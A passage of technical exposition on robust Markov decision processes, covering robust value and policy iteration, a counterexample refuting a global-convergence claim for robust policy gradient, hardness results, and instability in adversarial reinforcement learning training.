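The goal of the single-agent robust problem is already this kind of guarantee, so a Nash equilibrium is only a means of finding a robust policy and proving it optimal. A best stationary policy can exist without an equilibrium, as in the two-kernel example, where the best stationary policy was the fair coin. In the worked function, $x=-0.974$ is stable against every small change but fails the max-min test, because $x=1.024$ guarantees the agent about 0.40 more.

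## Which exact algorithms reach a robust policy, and where do they fail?

We assume that the states and actions are finite, the ambiguity set is fixed, and worst cases can be computed exactly, so any failure comes from the algorithm, not from noise or limited data. For rectangular sets, two forms of dynamic programming reliably reach a robust policy. Gradient methods apply to more kinds of sets, but they can stop at a bad policy even when the set contains only two kernels.

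### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any guess $v_0$ and applies the robust Bellman operator repeatedly, so that $v_{k+1}=Tv_k$. It works for s-rectangular sets because the operator is a contraction. To see why, suppose that $u(s)\le v(s)+d$ in every state. For any fixed action probabilities and kernel, replacing $v$ with $u$ raises the expected next value by at most $d$, because the probabilities sum to 1, and discounting reduces this to $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over kernels and then the maximum over action probabilities preserves the inequality, so $Tu\le Tv+\gamma d$. The same argument works with $u$ and $v$ swapped. If $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute difference in any state, then

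$$\|Tu-Tv\|\le\gamma\,\|u-v\|$$

Since $Tv^\star=v^\star$, the error after $k$ updates is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a starting guess of zero, the error is at most 10 at first and falls below 0.01 within 66 updates. With $\gamma=0.99$, it can start at 100, and reaching the same accuracy may take 917 updates. Although $v^\star$ is unknown during the run, the remaining error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the size of the last change.

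The agent then needs a policy. Let $\pi$ attain the maximum in $Tv$ for an estimate $v$ that is within $\epsilon$ of $v^\star$, and let $v^\pi$ be the worst-case value of $\pi$. If $T_\pi$ is the operator with the policy held fixed, which is also a contraction, then

$$\|v^\star-v^\pi\|\le\|Tv^\star-Tv\|+\|T_\pi v-T_\pi v^\pi\|\le\gamma\epsilon+\gamma\bigl(\epsilon+\|v^\star-v^\pi\|\bigr)$$

Rearranging gives a policy error of at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the value error is 0.01, the policy's worst-case value is guaranteed to be within 0.18 of the best worst-case value when $\gamma=0.9$, but only within 1.98 when $\gamma=0.99$.

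Each update requires solving a max-min problem in every state. When the actions in a state share one budget for deviations, Ho and colleagues solve this problem by searching for its value. For a trial value $\beta$, they compute the smallest deviation that lowers each action's expected value to $\beta$. If these deviations sum to no more than the budget, the true value is at most $\beta$. Otherwise it is higher. In the earlier example, two actions had a nominal mean of 6.2 and shared a budget of 0.1. Lowering both means to 5.7 requires a deviation of 0.05 per action, which adds up to the full budget, so the value is 5.7.

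With $S$ states and $A$ actions, an ordinary Bellman update takes on the order of $AS^2$ operations. Ignoring factors that depend only on the accuracy, this method takes $AS^2\log A$ for Kullback-Leibler sets, $AS^2\log S$ for weighted 1-norm sets and $AS^3$ for weighted 2-norm sets. A general-purpose solver takes about $A^3S^3$ in practice. For 100 states and 10 actions, the solver needs roughly a billion operations, while this method needs roughly ten million for weighted 2-norm sets.

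### Robust policy iteration

Policy iteration takes fewer but larger steps. In each round, the robust version, which game theorists call the Hoffman-Karp algorithm, first computes the worst-case value $v_k$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ by solving the adversary's decision problem completely. It then chooses a new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that attains the maximum in $Tv_k$. It stops when $Tv_k=v_k$.

The policies never get worse, because

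$$v_k=T_{\pi_k}v_k\;\le\;Tv_k=T_{\pi_{k+1}}v_k$$

Applying $T_{\pi_{k+1}}$ repeatedly can only raise the values further, and they converge to $v_{k+1}$. Each round therefore raises the values at least as much as one value iteration update from the same starting point. With an sa-rectangular set, the algorithm needs only deterministic policies. There are finitely many of these, and the algorithm never returns to one it has improved on, so it must stop.

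*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) bounds the number of rounds for sa-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. With 10 states, 3 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 13,820 rounds, compared with 59,049 deterministic policies. The total time is polynomial if $\gamma$ is fixed, but it isn't strongly polynomial, because each evaluation requires solving a linear program and the number of operations for that depends on how many digits the probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves a strongly polynomial bound for sa-rectangular ∞-norm sets, again with $\gamma$ fixed.

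Whether robust policy iteration is faster than value iteration depends on the problem. According to *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020), it tends to be faster when $\gamma$ is close to 1 but is suitable only for small problems. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) notes that it can be slower because every evaluation requires the adversary's optimal policy.

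### A shortcut that can cycle

In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method that needs less computation. Both players choose policies in response to the last value estimate, and the algorithm then evaluates that fixed pair of policies, which only requires solving linear equations. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) cites Van der Wal's (1978) finding that this method is faster than value iteration in practice. But Van der Wal also showed that it can loop forever over suboptimal policies.

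A game with one decision state is enough to produce a loop. In each round the agent can play safe, which pays 1 and always leads to another round. Or it can take a risk, which pays 3 if there is another round and 7.5 if the run ends. After a risk, the adversary chooses the probability $q$ of another round, anywhere from 1/3 to 1. The discount factor is 0.75. If $v$ is the estimated value of a new round, taking the risk is worth

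$$q\,(3+0.75v)+(1-q)\,7.5$$

This is linear in $q$, so the adversary only needs to consider $q=1$ and $q=1/3$.

| Estimate $v$ | Risk, $q=1$ | Risk, $q=1/3$ | Safe | Choices | Value if both choices stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | Risk, $q=1$ | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 10 | Safe | 4 |

The estimate alternates between 4 and 12 forever. The correct value is 8, which the agent gets by always taking the risk while the adversary uses $q=1/3$. The estimate of 12 is too high because it fixes the adversary at $q=1$. When another round is worth that much, the adversary would hurt the agent more by ending the run.

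Robust policy iteration avoids this mistake. If it starts with the safe policy, it computes a value of 4 and switches to taking the risk. The value of taking the risk, after the adversary responds, is 8. The algorithm then stops because playing safe is worth only $1+0.75\times8=7$. Value iteration also converges here, with estimates of 4, 6, 7.5, 7.875 and so on.

*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* cites proofs that several other natural variants loop on some inputs, and says that the guarantees for early versions by Satia and Lave and by White and Eldeib are in doubt. A safer way to save time is to hold only the agent's policy fixed and solve the adversary's problem approximately. Kaufman and Schaefer's robust modified policy iteration (2013) does this with a limited number of value-iteration steps, while partial policy iteration can use faster methods.

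### Gradients at a worst-case model

Dynamic programming generally doesn't apply to coupled sets, such as a list of two kernels that each describe the whole environment. Finding a fixed policy's worst case is still easy for such a list, because it only requires evaluating the policy under each kernel. Policy gradient methods use this worst case to improve the policy in small steps.

Papers on these methods usually minimise cost instead of maximising return, so lower numbers are better in what follows. The robust cost of a policy is $J(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_P(\pi)$, where $J_P$ is its expected discounted cost under kernel $P$. For a single kernel,

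$$\frac{\partial J_P}{\partial\pi(a|s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d_P(s)\,Q_P(s,a)$$

Here $d_P(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent in state $s$, and $Q_P(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. Projected subgradient descent computes this gradient at a worst-case kernel, takes a step of size $\eta$ against it, and then moves to the nearest valid policy.

If only one kernel is the worst case, the gradient of the robust cost is the gradient of the cost under that kernel. If several kernels tie for worst, the robust cost usually has a kink, because its slope jumps when the worst case switches between them. Any weighted average of the tied kernels' gradients is then a subgradient. In the coin-tossing example with two kernels, the worst-case return is 4.74 times the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, where $x$ is the probability of the first action. It has a kink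 at $x=0.5$, which is also the best policy.

A policy is stationary if some subgradient offers no first-order improvement in any allowed direction. Subgradient descent is guaranteed to come near such policies, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show with a smoothed version of the robust cost called the Moreau envelope:

$$M(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}\bigl\{J(\pi')+\rho\,\|\pi-\pi'\|^2\bigr\},\qquad \rho=\frac{2A}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

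A small gradient of $M$ at $\pi$ means that $\pi$ is close to a nearly stationary policy. After $N$ steps of size $1/\sqrt N$, the smallest such gradient so far is at most

$$N^{-1/4}\sqrt{\frac{4}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4A^2}{(1-\gamma)^7}}$$

With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound takes about $2.6\times10^{20}$ steps to reach 0.1, so it describes eventual behaviour but doesn't give a practical stopping time.

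Nor does being stationary make a policy good. That requires subgradient dominance, which bounds a policy's excess cost by its first-order improvement gap $G(\pi)$:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^\star)\le D\,G(\pi),\qquad G(\pi)=\min_{g}\,\max_{\pi'}\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\bigr)g(s,a)$$

The minimum is over the subgradients $g$ at $\pi$. For a single known kernel, this holds with $D=1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s))$, where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. Every state must have a positive starting probability, because the gradient carries no information about states that the run never visits.

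### The claim of global convergence

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, claimed a property of this kind for every compact ambiguity set. Their method has an inner loop that finds a kernel within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of the worst case, and an outer loop that then takes one gradient step on the policy. The tolerance shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ at each step, so early steps are quick and later errors don't cause oscillation. They concluded that the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best robust cost in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, even for coupled sets, as long as the inner loop meets its tolerance.

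In their experiments on 50 random problems of each of three sizes, the method's error relative to robust value iteration fell to zero, consistent with the theory. But the sets in these problems were all sa-rectangular or s-rectangular, so the experiments couldn't show whether the method fails on coupled sets.

Later papers built on the claim, which appeared at a conference in 2023. Kumar and colleagues relied on it to argue that their own method converges. In *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the three original authors and Shaohang Xu extended the two-loop approach to other kinds of policy update. In 2025, Kitamura and different co-authors claimed a stronger form of dominance. In a later erratum, they acknowledged errors in both their own proof and Wang and colleagues' proof, but gave no counterexample.

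### A trap with two kernels

Kitamura and colleagues gave the counterexample in April 2026. It has two ordinary states, left and right, and a toll state that the agent incurs a cost of 1 to leave. One ordinary state is home, and the two kernels differ only in whether home is left or right. Action 1 takes the agent home or keeps it there. Action 2 takes the agent from home to the toll state, but keeps it in place if it is in the other ordinary state. From the toll state, the agent moves to the ordinary state that isn't home. The run starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the toll state with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

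An agent that always takes action 1 incurs a cost only if it starts in the toll state, so its robust cost is 0.1, the lowest possible. An agent that always takes action 2 also incurs a cost one step later if it starts at home, so its cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$ under either kernel.

Now let the second agent take action 1 with small probability $x$ in the left state and $y$ in the right state. To first order, its costs are

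$$J_{\text{left}}\approx0.505-0.04x+7.33y,\qquad J_{\text{right}}\approx0.505+7.33x-0.04y$$

The subscript gives the location of home. If home is on the left, using action 1 there slightly delays the toll. Using it on the right is much worse, because it takes the agent from a place where it can stay for free back to where action 2 leads to the toll. The effects are reversed if home is on the right. The larger of the two costs is at least their average, which is about $0.505+3.64(x+y)$, so every small change from always taking action 2 raises the robust cost, which makes that policy a strict local minimum.

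The agent has to change its policy a lot before the cost falls below 0.505. If it takes action 1 with the same probability in both states, the robust cost is as follows.

| Probability of action 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust cost | 0.505 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step size, subgradient descent that starts at the bad policy never moves any action probability more than three times the step size from its starting value. A step that improves the policy under one kernel makes the other kernel the worst case, and the next step undoes the first.

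The example also shows where the earlier proofs went wrong. Wang and colleagues gave an upper bound on the excess cost, which is never negative, using an expression that contains the sum of the entries of $-\xi$, where $\xi$ is a subgradient. When costs are non-negative, the entries of $\xi$ are too, so the bound is zero or negative and the inequality can hold only at an optimal policy.

The 2025 proof used a minimax theorem to replace the tied kernels' gradients with all their weighted averages. This step is invalid because it can change the improvement gap. For example, if a player chooses $y$ from $\{-1,1\}$ to minimise the largest value of $xy$ over $-1\le x\le1$, the result is 1, but if the player can also choose averages of these two values, $y=0$ gives 0. In the counterexample, each kernel's gradient allows some improvement, but the average of the two allows none.

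### Why another algorithm does not solve the general problem

Kitamura and colleagues prove that the general problem is hard for every algorithm. Given a finite list of kernels with known costs, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best robust cost is NP-hard for any $\epsilon$ below $\gamma^3/(2(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this threshold is about 3.6, in problems where the cost ranges from 0 to about 7.3.

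The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three parts, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The ambiguity set has one kernel per clause. Under that kernel, the run goes from the start to the clause's own state, where the agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state. There the agent chooses true or false. If the choice satisfies the clause, the agent receives no penalty; otherwise, it receives a penalty of 1 at every later step.

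A stationary policy must use the same probabilities at a variable regardless of which clause led there. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the policy that follows it has zero cost under every kernel. If no assignment does, setting each variable to the value the policy is more likely to choose leaves at least one clause unsatisfied. Whichever of that clause's variables the agent picks, it then makes the costly choice with probability at least 0.5, so the robust cost is at least 3.6.

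The earlier Hamiltonian cycle argument shows only that evaluating a policy can be hard, and Ou and Bi's hardness result for finite sets concerns only exactly optimal policies. Here, even a rough approximation to the best policy is hard to find, although evaluating a policy and computing its subgradients are both easy.

The second hardness result applies to an sa-rectangular set of kernels, but the adversary also picks one cost function from a finite list for the whole run. This shared choice couples the states again. Finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is NP-hard for $\epsilon$ below $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$, or about 0.37 when $\gamma=0.9$. This matters for safety constraints, where a policy must keep several costs below their limits under every kernel. Kitamura and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard.

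These are worst-case results, and a particular problem can still be easy. In the two-kernel example, the designer can replace the pair with the smallest s-rectangular set containing it and run robust value iteration. Always taking action 1 has a cost of 0.1 even when the adversary can choose from this larger set, so value iteration finds the policy that gradient descent fails to find. In other problems, the larger set may make the policy too cautious.

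### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

The trap exists because the policy has two worst-case kernels, and improving it under one requires the opposite change from improving it under the other. Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient dominance holds, with the same constant $D$ as for a single kernel, if every state has a positive starting probability and the problem meets either of two conditions.

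One condition is that each policy has a unique worst-case kernel, though several cost functions may tie for worst. This condition covers problems in which only the costs are uncertain. It also covers convex Markov decision processes, such as imitation learning and pure exploration, whose objective is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

The other condition is that each policy has a robust action-value function, meaning that one of the tied worst-case models has a $Q(s,a)$ at least as high as the others' for every state and action. An action that improves on the policy under this model also improves on it under all the tied models. In the counterexample, taking action 2 on the left costs 0.9 if home is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The reverse holds on the right, so neither model has the higher $Q$ everywhere.

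This condition covers sa-rectangular sets and factor models. Evaluating a factor model can be NP-hard when rewards depend on the next state, but that does not contradict this result, where costs depend only on the current state and action.

Under either condition, the number of steps needed grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, the rate that Wang and colleagues claimed. Ordinary policy gradient needs only $1/\epsilon$, and no one knows whether the slower robust rate is unavoidable. The bound also contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, so it is useful mainly as proof that the method converges.

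Whether dominance holds for all s-rectangular sets seems to be still open as of December 2026. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does, and give an example that has dominance without meeting either condition. The agent wants to stay in a zero-cost state. One action keeps it there and the other leads to a permanent cost of 1 per step, and the two kernels swap the actions' effects. Both kernels give the same cost when the agent takes each action half the time. The robust cost has a kink at this policy, which is also the optimum, with a robust cost of about 8.2 when $\gamma=0.9$. The open question affects only gradient methods, because robust value iteration solves s-rectangular problems whether or not dominance holds.

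### Which later results still hold

The new theorem supplies the guarantee missing from Kumar and colleagues' method when the set is sa-rectangular, but not when it is s-rectangular. Kitamura and colleagues list two other works that assumed dominance too broadly, *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* and *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*. The second work's random search for a fixed policy's worst case doesn't need dominance, however. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which updates both players in the same loop, also reports convergence to a globally optimal policy in $1/\epsilon^4$ steps, though no result of this kind can hold for all compact sets.

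The refutation affects later papers less. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) acknowledge it and instead rely on separate dominance conditions for the agent and the adversary, which they prove from assumptions about how smoothly the policy, dynamics and costs vary. They also limit how much the kernel can change between the adversary's updates. This limit is probably essential, because in the two-kernel example the agent's condition holds for each kernel separately and the trap comes from switching between them.

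*Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still cites the original claim as valid, but its own guarantee doesn't depend on it. The goal is a data-collection policy that keeps the variance of an estimate low under the worst kernel. The variance under each kernel is convex in the chosen policy parameters, so the maximum over kernels is also convex, and ties can't create a false minimum.

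### Removing ties with a penalty

Multiple equilibria are relevant here because a policy can have several worst-case models. Each model may give a direction towards a better policy, but descent can stop if these directions conflict. Smoothing the kink isn't enough to fix this. In the counterexample, replacing the larger of the two costs with their average gives a smooth objective, but always taking action 2 is still a local minimum because the average also rises by about 3.64 per unit of $x$ or $y$. The adversary needs a single best kernel for the dominance property of an ordinary decision problem to apply.

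Regularisation can provide one by charging the adversary for departing from the nominal kernel $\hat P$. Suppose the adversary chooses $u$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ to maximise $cu$, where $c$ depends on the policy. At $c=0$ every $u$ ties, and the maximum, $|c|/2$, has a kink. With a penalty of weight $\tau$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{|u|\le0.5}\Bigl\{cu-\frac{\tau}{2}u^2\Bigr\}=\begin{cases}c^2/(2\tau)&\text{if }|c|\le\tau/2\\|c|/2-\tau/8&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

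Each $c$ now has one best $u$, and the kink has become a smooth curve. The penalty biases the maximum downward by up to $\tau/8$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this bias but makes the curve bend more sharply, so gradient steps have to be shorter.

The same reasoning bounds the bias in a full problem. If the penalty is at most $\Delta$ on the ambiguity set, the penalised robust cost lies between $J(\pi)-\Delta$ and $J(\pi)$ for every policy. The policy that minimises the penalised cost therefore has a true robust cost within $\Delta$ of the best.

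How large the penalty must be depends on the set. Kitamura and colleagues consider a Kullback-Leibler penalty with a separate, unrestricted choice of distribution for each state-action pair. The worst-case kernel is then unique for any positive $\tau$:

$$P(s'|s,a)\;\propto\;\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,\pi(a|s)\,v(s')}{\tau}\right)$$

where $v$ is the worst-case cost from each state. The kernel shifts further towards costly states for actions that the agent takes often.

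For a coupled set, they suggest subtracting $\tau/2$ times the squared distance between $P$ and the nominal kernel $\hat P$. The set must be convex, and $\tau$ must be large enough to outweigh the curvature of the cost. Wang and colleagues bound this curvature by $2\gamma S^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 16,200 for three states and $\gamma=0.9$. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the adversary can gain at most 10, so a $\tau$ this large keeps $P$ within about 0.035 of $\hat P$. The two kernels in the counterexample are about 3.5 apart. A smaller $\tau$ may be enough in practice, but one large enough to guarantee a unique worst case can remove nearly all the robustness.

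Making the ambiguity set convex lets descent leave the bad policy in the counterexample. If the adversary can use any mixture of the two kernels, the worst case for always taking action 2 is the even mixture, which gives a cost of 3.17. This mixture was not in the original set, and under it action 1 is better in both states, so descent moves away from always taking action 2. Always taking action 1 still has a cost of 0.1.

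In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same principle when only the objective is uncertain. If the objective is strongly concave in the adversary's parameter, the worst case is unique and the robust objective is differentiable. Without concavity, their algorithm adds terms that keep both players near reference points, because plain gradient steps can cycle. For policies with general parameters, they claim convergence only to stationary points, so the refutation doesn't affect their result.

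## Why does training against a learned adversary often fail to settle?

Robust policy iteration solves the adversary's problem completely in every round. That is impossible with neural policies and continuous forces, so researchers usually train the adversary by trial and error as well. Each player then learns in an environment that the other keeps changing. The policies may cycle without settling or destabilize the system, even if the game has an equilibrium. Gradient methods can also get stuck even when the adversary's problem is solved exactly.

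### Two policies trained in turn

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues wanted policies for simulated robots that would still work when the mass or friction changed. Nobody could list every possible change in advance, and random sampling rarely finds the conditions in which a policy does worst, so they trained a second neural network to find those conditions.

At each time step, both networks receive the state and choose their actions simultaneously. On the inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart, the adversary pushes the centre of the pole. On the two-legged walker it pushes both feet, and on the half-cheetah it pushes both feet and the torso.

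The agent and adversary networks start with random weights. The agent trains for several rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary does the same while the agent stays fixed, and the two phases repeat. Pinto and colleagues rejected a permanently fixed adversary because the agent could learn to counter its particular pushes.

The points of attack and the force limit define the implicit ambiguity set. The set is s-rectangular because the adversary sees the state but not the agent's current action, and can push differently in every state. It is also convex if the adversary can randomise freely over pushes. With finitely many states, actions and pushes, the game would therefore have an equilibrium, and robust value iteration would find it. If training still cycles, the cause is how the players learn.

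The original experiments compared 50 adversarial training runs per task with 50 runs of the same learning algorithm without an adversary. In tests without any disturbance, adversarial training gave a higher mean return on all four of the harder tasks. The best single policies differed much less. Adversarial training raised the best return from 5,093 to 5,444 on the half-cheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 on the walker. Its best return was slightly lower on the swimmer and the hopper, so much of the benefit on those two tasks came from having fewer bad runs. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their return when the testers changed the mass or friction, or trained a new adversary against the finished policy.

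The adversary learned sensible attacks. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up even more to stay under the pole, and could run out of track.

Pinto and colleagues say the two phases repeat until convergence, but they do not prove that the procedure converges. In their experiments, they stopped after 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable.

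### Going in circles

The simplest game with this problem has the return $xy$. The agent picks $x$ to raise it, the adversary picks $y$ to lower it, and the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. One can think of $x$ as how far a walker leans to brace itself and $y$ as the push it has been getting. Once the walker leans one way, the adversary does better by pushing the other way. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

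$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large.

Taking turns stops the divergence but does not make the players converge. If the adversary responds to the agent's new $x$ instead of the old one, the quantity $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ never changes, so the players keep circling at almost the same distance from the origin, which varies by about 5% for $\eta=0.1$. The divergence returns if each player takes many steps before the other moves. Thirty steps of 0.1 against a fixed opponent amount to one step of 3, and with phases of that length each round eventually multiplies the distance by about 6.9. In a real task the force limit would stop the growth, and the players would swing between extremes.

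Averaging $x$ and $y$ over time removes the circling. After 1,000 alternating steps from a distance of 1, both averages are within about 0.02 of zero. With simultaneous steps of constant size, averaging fails because the circles keep growing. Averaging is also hard to apply to neural policies. A network with the average of two networks' weights does not behave like the average of their policies, and even averaging action probabilities can produce a policy worse than either, as in the example of leaving or going on. The designer would instead have to store old policies and draw one at random for each run.

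An extragradient step looks ahead. Each player makes a trial step, computes the gradient at the point where the trial steps lead, and applies that gradient from the original point. For $xy$ this gives

$$x'=(1-\eta^2)x+\eta y,\qquad y'=(1-\eta^2)y-\eta x$$

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, so 1,000 steps of size 0.1 shrink the distance by a factor of about 145. Optimistic gradient steps have a similar effect with half the computation, because they reuse the previous gradient as the forecast.

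Unequal learning rates do not help with $xy$, where a faster adversary only makes the spiral grow faster. They can help when the adversary's own choice has curvature. Suppose the return is

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$$

Suppose an agent chooses $x$ to maximize $f(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$, while an adversary chooses $y$ to minimize it. The adversary's best response is $y=-2x$, which leaves the agent with $-\tfrac32x^2$, so the max-min choice is $x=0$. This is a Stackelberg solution but not a Nash equilibrium, because the agent would gain by moving away from 0 if $y$ stayed at 0. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps with step size 0.1, they spiral away from the solution. If the adversary's step size is four times as large, they converge to it, and their distance from it shrinks by about 9% per step on average.

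Gradients estimated from practice runs are noisy, and the noise undoes some of the progress made by extragradient steps. Suppose each gradient has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the game $xy$, an extragradient step of size $\eta$ removes a fraction of about $\eta^2$ of the squared distance to the equilibrium, while the noise adds about $2\sigma^2\eta^2$. The two effects balance at a squared distance of about $2\sigma^2$, so smaller steps don't bring the players any closer to the equilibrium.

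Zheng, Li and So (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that the averages still converge under noise, but that in practice people use the final iterate. To remedy this, they add a small quadratic penalty to each player's objective. In the game $xy$, a penalty of weight $w$ adds a pull proportional to $\eta w$, and smaller steps then reduce the effect of the noise. But the penalty biases the result, since it draws both players towards zero even when the solution is elsewhere.

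If the number of steps $T$ is known in advance, the error of the final iterate falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. The best earlier rate under comparable assumptions was about $T^{-1/7}$, which requires 128 times as many. Halving the error of the average of the iterates takes only four times as many. All these rates assume that the payoff is convex-concave, and the return of a neural policy generally is not.

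### Losing control of a linear system

According to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, a 2020 case study by Zhang, Hu and Başar found that the method of Pinto and colleagues can be unstable and have trouble converging even on linear-quadratic problems. In these problems, the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic. They are the standard test case of control theory because their exact solutions are known.

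A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A vehicle is at distance $s$ from the centre of its lane. At each step, the agent steers by $-Ks$ and the adversary pushes by $Ls$, which multiplies the distance by $1-K+L$. The agent pays the square of the distance plus the square of its own correction, and the adversary pays three times the square of its push. From a distance of 1, the agent's total cost is

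$$J(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-3L^2}{1-(1-K+L)^2}$$

as long as the distance shrinks. At the equilibrium, $K$ is about 0.823 and $L$ about 0.274, and the cost is about 1.82.

Without an adversary, the best choice is $K=0.618$. But a push with $L=0.618$ cancels that steering exactly, so the vehicle never returns to the centre. Each step adds a net 0.236 to the agent's cost, and the total grows without limit. The worst-case cost is finite only for $K$ between about 0.707 and 1.129, which excludes $K=0.618$.

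Alternating best responses can leave this range even from a safe start. Suppose the agent starts with $K=1$, which brings the vehicle back in one step. The adversary's penalty for pushing would exceed its gain, so its best response is $L=0$. The agent's best response to no push is $K=0.618$, which lets the adversary raise the cost without limit. If the agent then trains against $L=0.618$, the adversary's penalty exceeds the cost of being off-centre, so the agent gains by not steering at all and letting the vehicle drift away.

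A more cautious rule changes $K$ by one small gradient step at a time and lets the adversary find its worst push after each change in the agent. From $K=1$ with step size 0.1, the values are 0.8, 0.836, 0.818 and so on, approaching 0.823. With step size 0.2, the first step takes $K$ to 0.6, outside the safe range. This is hard to predict from the cost, which is only about 2.12 at the lower edge of the range but infinite just beyond it. Training is therefore reliable only if it starts with a robust controller and takes steps small enough to keep the controller robust.

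Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, identify the same difficulty in general. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of the set of stabilising controllers, which keeps gradient steps inside the set, but the robust cost can stay finite up to the edge. They prove that a policy gradient method that uses only sampled runs and takes several adversary steps per agent step still converges to the global solution of the finite-horizon problem, and that the controller keeps a certain level of robustness throughout. This guarantee is global, unlike those available for neural policies, but it depends on the linear-quadratic structure.

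### Anticipating the adversary's response

In the method of Pinto and colleagues, the agent treats the adversary as fixed while it learns. A Stackelberg gradient instead takes account of how the adversary's best response $y^\star$ will change:

$$\frac{df}{dx}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac{dy^\star}{dx}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

In the example with curvature, $dy^\star/dx=-2$, and the total is $-3x$. The agent then heads straight for zero, whatever the adversary is currently doing.

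Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use this gradient for neural policies because the agent's policy is chosen first and then exposed to an uncertain environment. With neural policies, the max-min and min-max values can also differ, so it matters which player leads. The method requires the second derivatives of the adversary's objective with respect to its weights, which form a matrix with 25 million entries for a small network with 5,000 weights. Because this matrix may not be invertible, Huang and colleagues add a constant to its diagonal. A larger constant brings the method closer to ordinary policy gradient. The guarantee is local and covers only training that is already near a suitable solution.

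They also softened the adversary's objective. In a highway-merging task, an adversary trained only to lower the agent's return learned to block the lane within about 20 iterations, and the agent's reward stayed at its minimum for the rest of training. The task remained solvable when the adversary was trained to raise the agent's regret instead.

One experiment separated the effect of the update rule from that of the softer objective. It trained a lunar lander with delayed controls against the regret-based adversary, using three update rules. The Stackelberg gradient gave steadier training and less variation over five runs than alternating single steps or taking three adversary steps per agent step, so the softer objective was not the only source of the improvement.

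Training is also difficult because the critic must track two changing policies. The critic is a network that estimates future returns and supplies the gradients for both players. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes the critic the leader of a three-player game. The critic's updates account for how both policies will respond to its estimates, and the adversary learns faster than the agent.

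Wang and colleagues prove that the weights converge to a strict local solution if training starts close enough to it, the adversary is fast enough and the critic is slow enough. A fast adversary also makes stationary points that are not solutions unstable, so a small disturbance can push the weights away from them. The theorem gives no method for finding a good starting point, and training may still converge to a poor local solution.

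They tested the components separately with two standard learning algorithms, A2C and SAC. The table gives the trained controllers' results against adversaries from the full method, measured by win rate on the pendulum and return on the half-cheetah.

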